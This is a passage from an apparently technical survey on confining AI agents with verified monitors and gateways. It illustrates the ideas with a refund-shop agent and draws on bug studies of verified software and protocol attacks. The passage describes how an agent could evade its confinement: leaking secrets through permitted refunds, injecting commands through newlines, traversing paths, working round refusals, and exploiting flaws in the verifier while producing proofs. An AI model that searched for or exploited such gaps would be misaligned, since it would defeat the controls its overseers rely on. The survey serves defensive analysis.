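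Type systems can do better than monitors because they analyze the program's code, which determines all its runs. TACIT applies only pure functions to classified text and keeps the result sealed, so the output the agent sees cannot depend on that text, apart from leaks through timing. This rule is also stricter than necessary, since TACIT would reject a function that reads the complaint letter and then prints "done", although the output would be the same for every letter. Schneider's theorem does not cover compilers and other tools that examine a program before it runs, and he left open how much more they can enforce.

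Engineers can also check secrecy by treating two copies of a program, each with a different secret, as one larger system. Comparing the copies then becomes checking an ordinary property of that system. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how existing industrial tools can verify hyperproperties, such as secrecy, in this way. The method suits a short program, but if the language model sees the secret, the analysis would have to cover billions of parameters. A designer therefore has to keep the secret from the model, as TACIT does, or restrict what the model can send after seeing it.

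### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule, by using its permissions in an unforeseen way. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory to keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler was allowed to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

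Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler was acting for both the user and Tymshare, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file. Tymshare tried to fix such problems by adjusting its access rules, but each new permission opened holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. The condition for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

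The refund shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the agent a second tool for correcting prices in the order database. The agent changes an 80-dollar order to 800 dollars and then refunds 800 dollars. The monitor correctly applies its rule and allows the refund, because it does not exceed the price in the database. That rule was adequate until the shop added the price tool. A monitor could enforce the missing rule, "no refund on an order after the agent has changed its price", with the same two states as the rule about reading and sending, but someone has to think of the rule first.

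Hardy's solution was to have the user hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of such attacks and proved that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. An attacker may influence the deputy's choice among its own capabilities without ever naming the target. For example, a customer who falsely writes "my parcel arrived damaged" could lead the agent to pay from a compensation fund that the customer cannot access.

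Rajani and colleagues also found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all such attacks, but the restrictions would make a programming language useless for almost every practical purpose. Tracking where data comes from prevents the same attacks with fewer restrictions, or with none if the tracking includes the data's influence on which instructions run. CaMeL's labels apply this tracking to agents.

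A gateway can also compare each call with what the user asked for. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway built to stop calls that are valid and authorized but contradict the request. The agent must state the purpose of each call, and the gateway checks that statement against its own records, including a record of the user's request. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the gateway admitted none of the 96 clear contradictions among them. It would stop the price change if the customer had asked only for a refund. If an employee had asked the agent to fix the price and then refund the order, both calls would match the request, and the gateway could catch a wrong amount only if the record specified the amounts.

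### A guarantee that holds for any agent

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that a program can enforce its policy on an agent of any ability and with any aims. They verify the agent framework, the software that receives the actions the model chooses and carries them out. The proof represents the model as a procedure without a body that may return any value of type "action". The Dafny verifier has to show that the framework obeys its policy for every such value, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model works or what its aims are.

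The theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework. M is a simple abstract model, and I is a detailed model of how the framework operates. In both, an action arrives, the framework produces an event (such as a payment or a refusal), and its state changes. Moon and Varshney assume that:

1. M obeys its policy at every step, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
2. I refines M. This means that there is a relation between their states that holds at the start. Whenever I takes a step from related states, M can take a matching step with the same action, and the new states are related again. If M's step obeys M's policy, I's step obeys I's policy.

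**Then I obeys its policy at every step, however the agent chooses its actions.**

The shop's cumulative cap shows how the proof works. Let p be the order's price. M stores a single number u, the total refunded so far. When a request for amount a arrives, if u + a ≤ p, M pays it and adds a to u. Otherwise M rejects the request. I stores a list of payments, adds them up for each request and makes the same comparison. The states of M and I are related when u equals the sum of the list.

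At the start, u is zero and the list is empty, so the relation holds. Suppose it holds before some request. Then both descriptions compare the same total with p and reach the same decision. If the request is paid, u and the sum of the list both grow by a. If it is refused, neither changes. The relation therefore holds after every request. Since M never lets u exceed p, the sum of I's list never exceeds p. The general proof uses the same step-by-step argument, known as simulation. It depends only on the action that has arrived, so it holds whether a confused model or a skilled attacker chose that action.

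Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. The agent may read files only in its workspace, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny also generated the Python code that runs, so the trusted computing base includes the Dafny compiler. It also includes the code that turns the model's output into typed actions. In one test, a generated rule about tools passed every check even though it constrained nothing, so a successful proof does not guarantee a useful rule.

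Dafny can verify both of the theorem's assumptions, but the deployed system also depends on two conditions that Dafny cannot verify. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes goes through the framework. The theorem does not cover direct network access, bugs in Python or flaws in the operating system, so Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox beneath the framework. They also note that if the framework lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the guarantee is only whatever the command tool itself ensures.

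The policy must also express what its author meant. PocketFlow's policy is meant to keep the agent inside its workspace, but the printed theorem requires only that each file path start with the workspace's name. If the workspace is `/shop`, the path `/shop/../payroll` passes this test, although on most systems it leads to `/payroll`. The test also accepts `/shop-old/payroll`, which is also outside the workspace. Unless other code cleans up or blocks such paths, the agent could read the payroll and the theorem would still be true.

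The theorem does not establish secrecy either. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It keeps the bit secret in the sense that its possible outputs are the same whatever the bit is. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement of this one, but it leaks the secret. An unrestricted model resembles the first system, since it could send any permitted message whatever the secret is, but the real agent may resemble the second. Observational determinism would survive refinement, because removing runs cannot create a new pair of runs that look different, but an agent that may choose any action already violates it. Moon and Varshney's approach can therefore stop an agent from sending data to an address that is not on a list, but it cannot stop the agent from encoding the data in a permitted refund.

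### The dispute over what remains

Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable AI cannot defeat the verified layer through its typed actions. In their view, the main remaining question is whether the specification matches the running software, and progress on this question depends on engineering effort rather than on the AI's capability. They treat agent frameworks as conventional software, which engineers know how to specify and verify.

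In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) have a larger goal, which is to give AI systems quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. Each guarantee would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. They are optimistic about engineering and cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to specify complex tasks without a "substantial gap" between the specification and what people intend, and they suggest using several specifications at once.

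In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this plan only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong, but still wants formal verification as one method among several.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson illustrates the objection with the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. This did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80 percent.

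Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can still support a valid proof. If measurements later contradict the model, a runtime monitor can switch the system to a more cautious mode. In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. Skeptics doubt that such cautious models are feasible where people are involved, and a commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build one of human psychology.

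Much of this disagreement is about what the guarantee should cover. For "payments on this order never exceed 80 dollars", the world model consists of a database and a payment system, and Dickson's objections have little force. For "the agent never harms a customer", the model would have to cover what customers do after they read the agent's emails. A conservative model would have to include almost any reaction, and a verifier that relied on it would block almost every email.

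Moon and Varshney's optimism is justified for glue code and largely for mediation, since engineers can examine both and replace weak parts. It is less convincing for the policy, because proving more about the existing rules will not reveal that the shop forgot the rule about changed prices. Moon and Varshney themselves list an incomplete policy among the ways a deployed system can fail.

### Flaws that an agent searches for

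An agent that searches for gaps can trigger faults that ordinary use would almost never reach. It may search without being malicious, either because it is following planted instructions or because it is trying to get around a refusal to finish its task.

Suppose the shop's glue code mishandles one refund request in a billion. With 100,000 ordinary requests a year, the chance of triggering the bug in a given year is about 1 in 10,000. An agent that can read the code may work out which request triggers the bug and send it on the first day.

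For faults in the trusted components, the relationship can be written as

**P(T fails) = θ × h(c).**

Here θ is the probability that an exploitable flaw exists, and h(c) is the probability that an agent of ability c triggers an existing flaw during the year. h(c) rises with the agent's ability but cannot exceed 1, so P(T fails) never exceeds θ. This partly supports Moon and Varshney, because the worst case for fixed software does not depend on the agent. Rushby's bound, which uses the probability that software is imperfect, holds against an agent that searches for flaws for the same reason.

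The actual risk can still rise sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 10 percent and the shop's current agent has a 1 percent chance of triggering a flaw if one exists. The yearly risk is then 0.1 percent. If a stronger model has a 90 percent chance, the risk rises to 9 percent with the same monitor. Years of safe operation with a weak agent are therefore poor evidence about a strong one.

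Environment assumptions can be worse, because some of them are claims about what the agent can do. "The agent cannot guess the staff password" and "the agent cannot talk an employee into issuing a refund by hand" may be true of one model but not of its successor. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude manipulation from their guarantee. With assumptions like these, the agent's ability affects whether a weakness exists at all, so a more capable agent can make even the worst case worse.

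How much harm an agent can do within the rules also depends on how capable it is. With 20 tools, an agent can form 3.2 million sequences of five calls, ignoring arguments. Human reviewers cannot examine them all, but a capable agent may find the few that do damage. Before deployment, developers can search for harmful sequences with an equally capable model and add rules against those it finds. This lowers the risk only if the search finds the gaps the agent would have found.

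Having several safeguards also helps less when an agent searches for requests that all of them miss. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent checks that each miss one bad request in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to such an agent, because it doesn't choose requests at random. Detailed error messages can help it search. Zhu and Wang warn that an attacker could use a gateway's explanations to adjust the next attempt, and they recommend vague error messages and limits on the number of attempts.

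Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT as evidence that searching matters. It had been tested for months, but users circumvented its safety precautions within a day of its release. They may have succeeded because many people tried, rather than because they were skilled. Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Moon and Varshney measure how h(c) grows with an agent's ability, so an operator who switches to a stronger model has no basis for assuming that the old failure rate still applies.

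## Systematic searches for bugs in verified software

However capable an agent is, it can only trigger flaws that exist. Researchers have looked for such flaws in verified databases, compilers and cryptographic libraries after the developers had published their proofs. They found almost no bugs in the code that the proofs cover, but they did find bugs in the code around it, in the specifications, and in the tools that build and run the programs. A confined agent depends on its own version of each of these.

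### The proved code

Fonseca and colleagues, who found the Verdi crash described earlier, spent more than eight months examining Verdi, IronFleet and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers read the code and the specifications, wrote tests, and built a fuzzer, a program that feeds a system unexpected inputs. Theirs duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and faked errors from the operating system. They searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement, which programmers often get wrong. They found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol.

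For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many users who report problems. But the proofs seem to have removed protocol bugs, which persist in mature software.

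Tests of CompCert gave a similar result. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. In 2011, the developers of Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, reported on three years of testing 11 C compilers. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for one whose output differed from the others. They found bugs in every compiler, more than 325 in all. The other compilers made mistakes in their middle stages, which optimize the program, but the testers found no mistranslation in CompCert's middle stages, which are proved correct. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could no longer find any mistranslation.

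One of the testers later ran two million more programs through newer versions, again without finding a mistranslation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unverified compilers GCC and Clang mistranslated only one of the two million programs with their optimizers off.

A more recent test concerns lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

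**decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.**

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger used the AI model Claude to attack the program in April 2026. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, Claude's 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They exposed no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they did expose a crash in its archive reader, which has no proofs, and a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on.

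Proved code can crash if the proof doesn't cover the resources the code uses. When a Verdi server falls behind, another server lists the entries it has missed, using a function that comes from proved code and calls itself once per entry. With more than 500,000 missing entries, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the glue-code bugs, since the proof assumed unlimited memory. A monitor that adds up an order's past refunds in the same way could crash on a very long history. The shop would then lose some service if the gateway blocks calls while the monitor is down, or the agent would be unconfined if the gateway lets them through.

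### Glue code and other unproved parts

Of the 16 bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' table, 11 were in glue code, 2 in specifications and 3 in verification tools. Five of the glue-code bugs involved communication, three involved disk operations and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no glue-code bugs.

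One of the communication bugs let a client inject commands. Verdi's glue code sent each command as text, with spaces between its parts and a newline at the end, but did not distinguish these from spaces and newlines in the client's own data. Fonseca and colleagues stored "value1", "value2" and "value3" under the names "key1", "key2" and "key3". They then requested a key whose name contained "key1", a newline and a second command, "GET key2". The server parsed this as two commands and executed both.

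The client read one reply per request, so it took "value1" and left "value2" waiting. From then on, every answer came one request late. A request for key1 returned "value2", a request for key2 returned "value1", and a request for key3 returned "value2". The proved core answered every command correctly, but the glue code gave it a command that the client never issued as a separate request. To fix the bug, the developers would have to escape special characters in the data or send each part's length before the part.

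The refund shop could have the same bug. Suppose the refund tool also takes a note to the customer, and the glue code passes approved calls to the payment system as lines of text. If the agent writes a note that contains a newline and a second refund command, the monitor approves one refund and the payment system makes two. The agent may do this unintentionally, by copying text from a customer's letter into the note.

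The first mistranslations that the Csmith developers found in CompCert were in its unproved front end, which reads the C source. One program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. Five other bugs were similar, and CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proofs to more of the front end.

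In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the other parts on which CompCert's guarantee depends. They covered the official releases and two extended versions, one of which they had helped to develop. None of the known problems was in a proved part. Most were in the last stage, which expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as assembly text. One extended version printed "nand" instructions as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit. On four processor families, a wrong test for overlapping registers made CompCert produce incorrect code for copying memory, which no later tool rejected.

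Monniaux and Boulmé attribute the bugs to tedious code with many cases that nobody had tested systematically. Some of the bugs remained because programs rarely use the affected instructions. In a confined agent, the corresponding code turns an approved call into a request to the payment system. Errors in this code are likely to last longest in tools the agent seldom uses, such as one for foreign-currency refunds.

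The crash in lean-zip's archive reader has a simpler cause. The reader takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop. The `unzip` program checks the size first. An agent's adapter could fail the same way if it uses a length or count supplied by the agent without checking it.

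MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention further interface bugs in FSCQ, a verified file system. In one, the glue code called the wrong proved function. A gateway would have the same bug if it sent refund requests to the function that checks discounts.

### Wrong and vacuous specifications

IronFleet's code recognized repeated requests and executed each only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider this property part of their promised guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. In a payment system, a client that gets no answer usually sends its request again. If the specification allows repeated execution, a customer may get two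 refunds for one request even though the proof still holds.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, looked for such errors in aws-c-common, a C library on which Amazon's encryption software depends. Amazon's engineers had written 169 checks in C and run them through a bounded model checker, a tool that examines every possible execution up to a size limit. The result depends on the specification just as a machine-checked proof does, although it isn't strictly such a proof. Priya and colleagues spent a year adapting all 169 checks to a second tool and most of them to two more. They report no new bugs in the library itself but list six faults in the specifications. They also report that the original tool had never analyzed one library function, because it substituted its own version. The library's version breaks a rule of the C language, and they do not know whether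 this has any effect in practice.

One of the faulty specifications was vacuous because a condition used "and" instead of "or". The condition could never be true, so the tool never reached the check that depended on it. The fault lasted at least two years, although the coverage report showed that the line never ran. In the shop, the rule might be "forbid refunds on orders less than one day old or more than 90 days old". With "and" in place of "or", it forbids nothing. Cedar's analysis would report this mistake before deployment.

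Another fault is harder to detect because the check did run. It was supposed to confirm that a function reports an error when the product of two numbers is too large to store, but it tested whether their sum was too large. To save computing time, Amazon's engineers had limited one of the numbers to zero or the largest possible value, and in those two cases the wrong test gives the right answer. The engineers corrected the test, but the tool replaces the library's multiplication with its own during verification, so the corrected check does not examine any of the code that customers run.

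Priya and colleagues found some errors when they stopped assuming that requests for memory always succeed. Amazon then reviewed all its proofs made with this tool and fixed many problems. Similarly, if a shop tested its rules only with a database that always returns a record, it would not learn what its monitor does when the record is missing.

CompCert's specifications contained a different kind of error. They describe which processor registers each internal instruction overwrites, and Monniaux and Boulmé report that these descriptions were wrong for several instructions on three processor families. The generated code was still correct, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But if a developer had added a common optimization that relied on the descriptions, CompCert would have produced incorrect code and every proof would still have passed.

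Monitors for agents rely on similar descriptions of what each tool does. Suppose the shop declares that its refund tool only moves money, but the tool also emails a receipt with the customer's address. This may be harmless while the receipt goes to the customer. If the shop later lets customers send receipts to someone else, the tool can reveal the address to a stranger, and the monitor will treat the call as an ordinary payment.

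### Tools, runtimes and translation

IronFleet's build script could accept a program whose proof had never succeeded. The verifier printed the number of proof errors and, on a separate line, a warning if the prover had crashed. The script read only the error count when deciding whether to build the program. Since a crashed prover reports no proof errors, the script accepted any program after a crash, including one that asserted an obvious falsehood. The prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because its package mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. A team that rebuilds its monitor after every policy change runs the same risk if its build script treats a crash as success.

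All the critical tool bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in such supporting code rather than in the part that reasons about proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug per year in Coq, but they think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally prove a false statement without noticing. Their view is less reassuring when an AI agent writes the proofs, as in lean-zip. An agent under pressure to produce a proof may find a flaw that an honest mathematician would never encounter. Fonseca and colleagues note that the verifier's correctness matters more if the programmer is an adversary.

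The memory fault in Lean's runtime is an arithmetic error. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it computes this sum in a 64-bit number that returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a program asks for the largest possible n, the runtime computes

**(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 23 (modulo 2⁶⁴).**

The Lean 4 runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more into them, which overwrites other memory. A crafted 156-byte archive could trigger this bug, which was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was awaiting approval when the blogger wrote. The proofs remained valid because they assume a correct runtime. LeanGuard's decision procedure is also written in Lean. A monitor of this kind would be exposed if its glue code read a message without first limiting the length declared by the agent.

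A translator can also make the proved model differ from the program that runs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* examines hax, a tool that translates Rust programs into F*, a proof language. In Rust's debug mode, a program stops if a number grows too large for its field. In release mode, which companies normally ship, the number silently starts again from a low value. The translation follows debug mode, so a proof can rule out a wrong result that the shipped program may still produce. The refund monitor that recorded 735.36 dollars as 80 had this kind of fault.

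Symbolic Software wrote five examples of such gaps, and three passed full verification. The examples show what the tool would accept and are not faults found in code that anyone uses. The firm also confirmed that hax verifies simple functions with bounded loops as promised. Cedar has a comparable gap between its proved model and its production code.

### The dispute over libcrux

The most contested search concerns libcrux, a Rust cryptography library from the Paris company Cryspen. It implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised "the highest level of assurance". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who writes for Symbolic Software, began publishing reports of faults in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs in February 2026. Both companies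 have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software sells security services.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine was in hpke-rs, which numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. The counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reuses old numbers with the same key, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. If a monitor numbered its approvals this way, it could eventually accept an old approval for a new payment.

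Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen and its chief research scientist, replied on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two bugs, both in unproved parts, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He had introduced one of them himself, in a fallback for processors that lack a certain instruction. The test machines had the instruction, so the fallback never ran during testing. GitLab's advisory lists wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures among the bug's effects.

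Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older library by some of the same researchers. Firefox and Linux use parts of it. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of code from verified source and add 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, which is just over 1 percent of the code.

Kobeissi answered the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) presents two errors in the ML-KEM specification and one false statement in a proof. The first error concerns a step that expands a small number y of d bits. With q = 3329, the standard requires

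**Decompress(y) = ⌊(q·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.**

The term 2^(d−1) is half the divisor, which makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The specification used 1664 instead, the right constant for the reverse operation. For d = 1 and y = 0, the correct result is 0, but the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832. The second error was a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The false statement in the proof was that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in a single bit.

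No one at Cryspen had noticed because the build never checked the relevant proofs. It skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that included them. The project's status page still listed the module with the false statement as fully verified.

In both cases where the specification was wrong, the Rust code computed the right values, so the errors did not harm users. Bhargavan's statement about the code is correct to that extent, but the claim of verification is unsupported for at least these modules, because a proof that nobody has checked gives no guarantee. Running the missing proofs would probably have exposed the errors, since correct code cannot satisfy a specification that requires a different result. An operator who buys a verified monitor for an agent faces the same risk if the vendor's build skips some of the proofs.

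Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports the fourth fault inside the boundary, a wrong description of a processor's multiplication instruction, much like CompCert's wrong register descriptions. It also reports two faults in the code that verifies ML-DSA signatures, both of which Cryspen fixed in March.

The two sides also disagree about how Cryspen handled the reports. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed corrections and adopted the same changes four days later. Cryspen's advisory of February 12, which GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi. In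 Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*, a critic calls Kobeissi's conduct disproportionate and doubts that it was in good faith. The dispute does not affect the technical findings, which anyone can check against the published code.

### From fault counts to failure rates

The table leaves out CompCert, for which Monniaux and Boulmé give no total.

| Software searched | Proved program code | Glue code and other unproved code | Specifications and proofs | Tools and runtime |
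|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi, IronFleet and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 11, including one crash in code generated from proved code | 2 | 3 |
| aws-c-common (Priya and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The zeros in the first column are the most consistent result, and they come from people who were trying to find bugs. Kobeissi also had an incentive to find them. The other columns partly reflect where each team looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system and the core of the verifier from their search. Fuzzers find crashes and memory faults, but they can't detect when a specification omits an intended requirement. Priya and colleagues found mostly specification errors because they ran existing specifications through new tools. The table therefore doesn't measure how dangerous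 glue code is relative to specifications.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to turn into a failure rate. Suppose a program fails on each input with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. For the 105.8 million runs of lean-zip, 3/n is about 1 in 35 million. A monitor that failed at that rate and handled 100,000 requests a year would have about a 0.3 percent chance of failing each year.

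But a fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones, so its runs are not independent. Its inputs also do not resemble a shop's requests, and the calculation does not cover an agent that searches for flaws.

The studies contain little evidence of actual harm. The distributed systems were prototypes, and Priya and colleagues found no harm to Amazon's customers. Kobeissi reports that one libcrux bug, which involved the order of bytes in a number, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, but the abstract gives no count. Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for one group of libcrux bugs, but the score reflects how badly an attack could disrupt a service, not how often attacks have occurred.

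Most verified software has had no comparable public search. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use. It covers only CompCert and HACL* from the software discussed here, and the figures for HACL* come from its own developers. An operator can use these studies to decide which parts of an agent's monitor to examine first, but would need records from running systems to estimate how often those parts fail.

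## Case reports of proofs that held while the system failed

Bug counts indicate where faults tend to lie, but case reports are needed to explain how an attack can succeed despite a correct proof. Three security protocols provide well-documented examples. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, for example to establish who is speaking or to agree on a key. Researchers had correctly proved a property of each protocol, but attackers could still defeat the protocol because a premise of the proof was false in practice. In a fourth case, from 2026, the proof checker accepted false proofs. All four false premises have counterparts in the confinement of an agent.

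### A dishonest participant in Needham–Schroeder

Needham and Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It is meant to assure two parties, A and B, that each is really talking to the other. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, but only B can decrypt it. Write {m}K_B for a message m encrypted this way. If A and B already know each other's public keys, three messages remain:

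1. A sends B the message {N_A, A}K_B, where N_A is a fresh random number.
2. B sends A the message {N_A, N_B}K_A, where N_B is B's own random number.
3. A sends B the message {N_B}K_B.

Only B can decrypt message 1, so when N_A comes back, A concludes that B is there. B concludes the same about A when N_B comes back.

In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham published a logic for working out what the parties to such a protocol may believe. The logic allowed for hostile outsiders but did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants. Burrows, Abadi and Needham treated the two numbers as secrets between A and B. They and the protocol's designers suggested that later messages could include the numbers as proof of the sender's identity.

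Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder I who is also an ordinary user of the network. A may therefore start a session with I willingly, and I can use that session to impersonate A:

1. A sends I the message {N_A, A}K_I.
2. I decrypts it, encrypts the contents with B's key and sends {N_A, A}K_B to B.
3. B believes that A is calling and answers with {N_A, N_B}K_A. I intercepts this message, cannot read it, and forwards it to A.
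4. A is expecting a message of exactly this form from I, so A decrypts it and sends back {N_B}K_I.
5. I now knows N_B and sends {N_B}K_B to B.

B believes it has a session with A, and the intruder knows both numbers. Lowe writes that if B is a bank, the intruder can order it to transfer £1,000 out of A's account and include the numbers as proof. A had chosen to talk to the intruder and revealed the secrets to it, so the intruder could misuse them without breaking any encryption.

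Lowe's repair adds B's name to message 2, which becomes {B, N_A, N_B}K_A. If I forwards this message, A finds B's name instead of I's and stops. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) describes how he used FDR, an automated checking tool, to find the attack and then to show that the repaired protocol is secure in a small system. A further proof extended this result to systems of any size.

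The false premise was the environment assumption that everyone who takes part in the protocol is honest. A monitor for an agent relies on a similar assumption when it accepts evidence relayed by other people. Suppose the shop's monitor allows a refund to a new bank account only after the customer repeats a one-time code sent to her phone. A dishonest courier she has hired contacts the agent in her name and requests a refund to the courier's own account. When the code arrives, the courier tells her it confirms her delivery, and she reads it out. The monitor finds a valid, unused code and allows the refund, in line with its proof. Lowe's repair works here too, if the text message with the code names the shop, the amount and the account. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action, but this protects the customer only if she sees that action before she confirms it.

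### A key installed twice in WPA2

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi connections. When a laptop joins a network, it runs a four-way handshake with the access point. The two already share a secret, which may be the Wi-Fi password. The access point sends a random number, the laptop replies with another, and both use a fixed function to compute a session key from the secret and the two numbers. In the third message, the access point tells the laptop to install the key, or start using it, and in the fourth, the laptop confirms that it has.

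*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves the handshake correct, including the secrecy of the session key, with a separate proof for each part of the protocol. Other researchers had proved the encryption method secure, according to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017).

The encryption method numbers the packets. For packet number n, the session key produces a string of bits k(n), and the sender combines it with the plain text p to get the encrypted packet c = p ⊕ k(n). The symbol ⊕ stands for a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The sender must never use the same number twice with the same key. If it does, an attacker can combine the two encrypted packets:

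**c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k(n)) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k(n)) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.**

The key's contribution cancels out, so an attacker who can guess one of the texts, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, can compute the other.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to force such a repetition. The attacker relays messages between the laptop and the access point but holds back the fourth. The laptop has already installed the key and begun to send data, but the access point has received no confirmation, so it repeats the third message. The laptop then installs the same key again, which resets the packet number, so its next packets reuse earlier numbers. The attacker never needs the session key, so the proof of its secrecy remained true but did not prevent the attack. The flaw was in the standard, so every implementation of WPA2 was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

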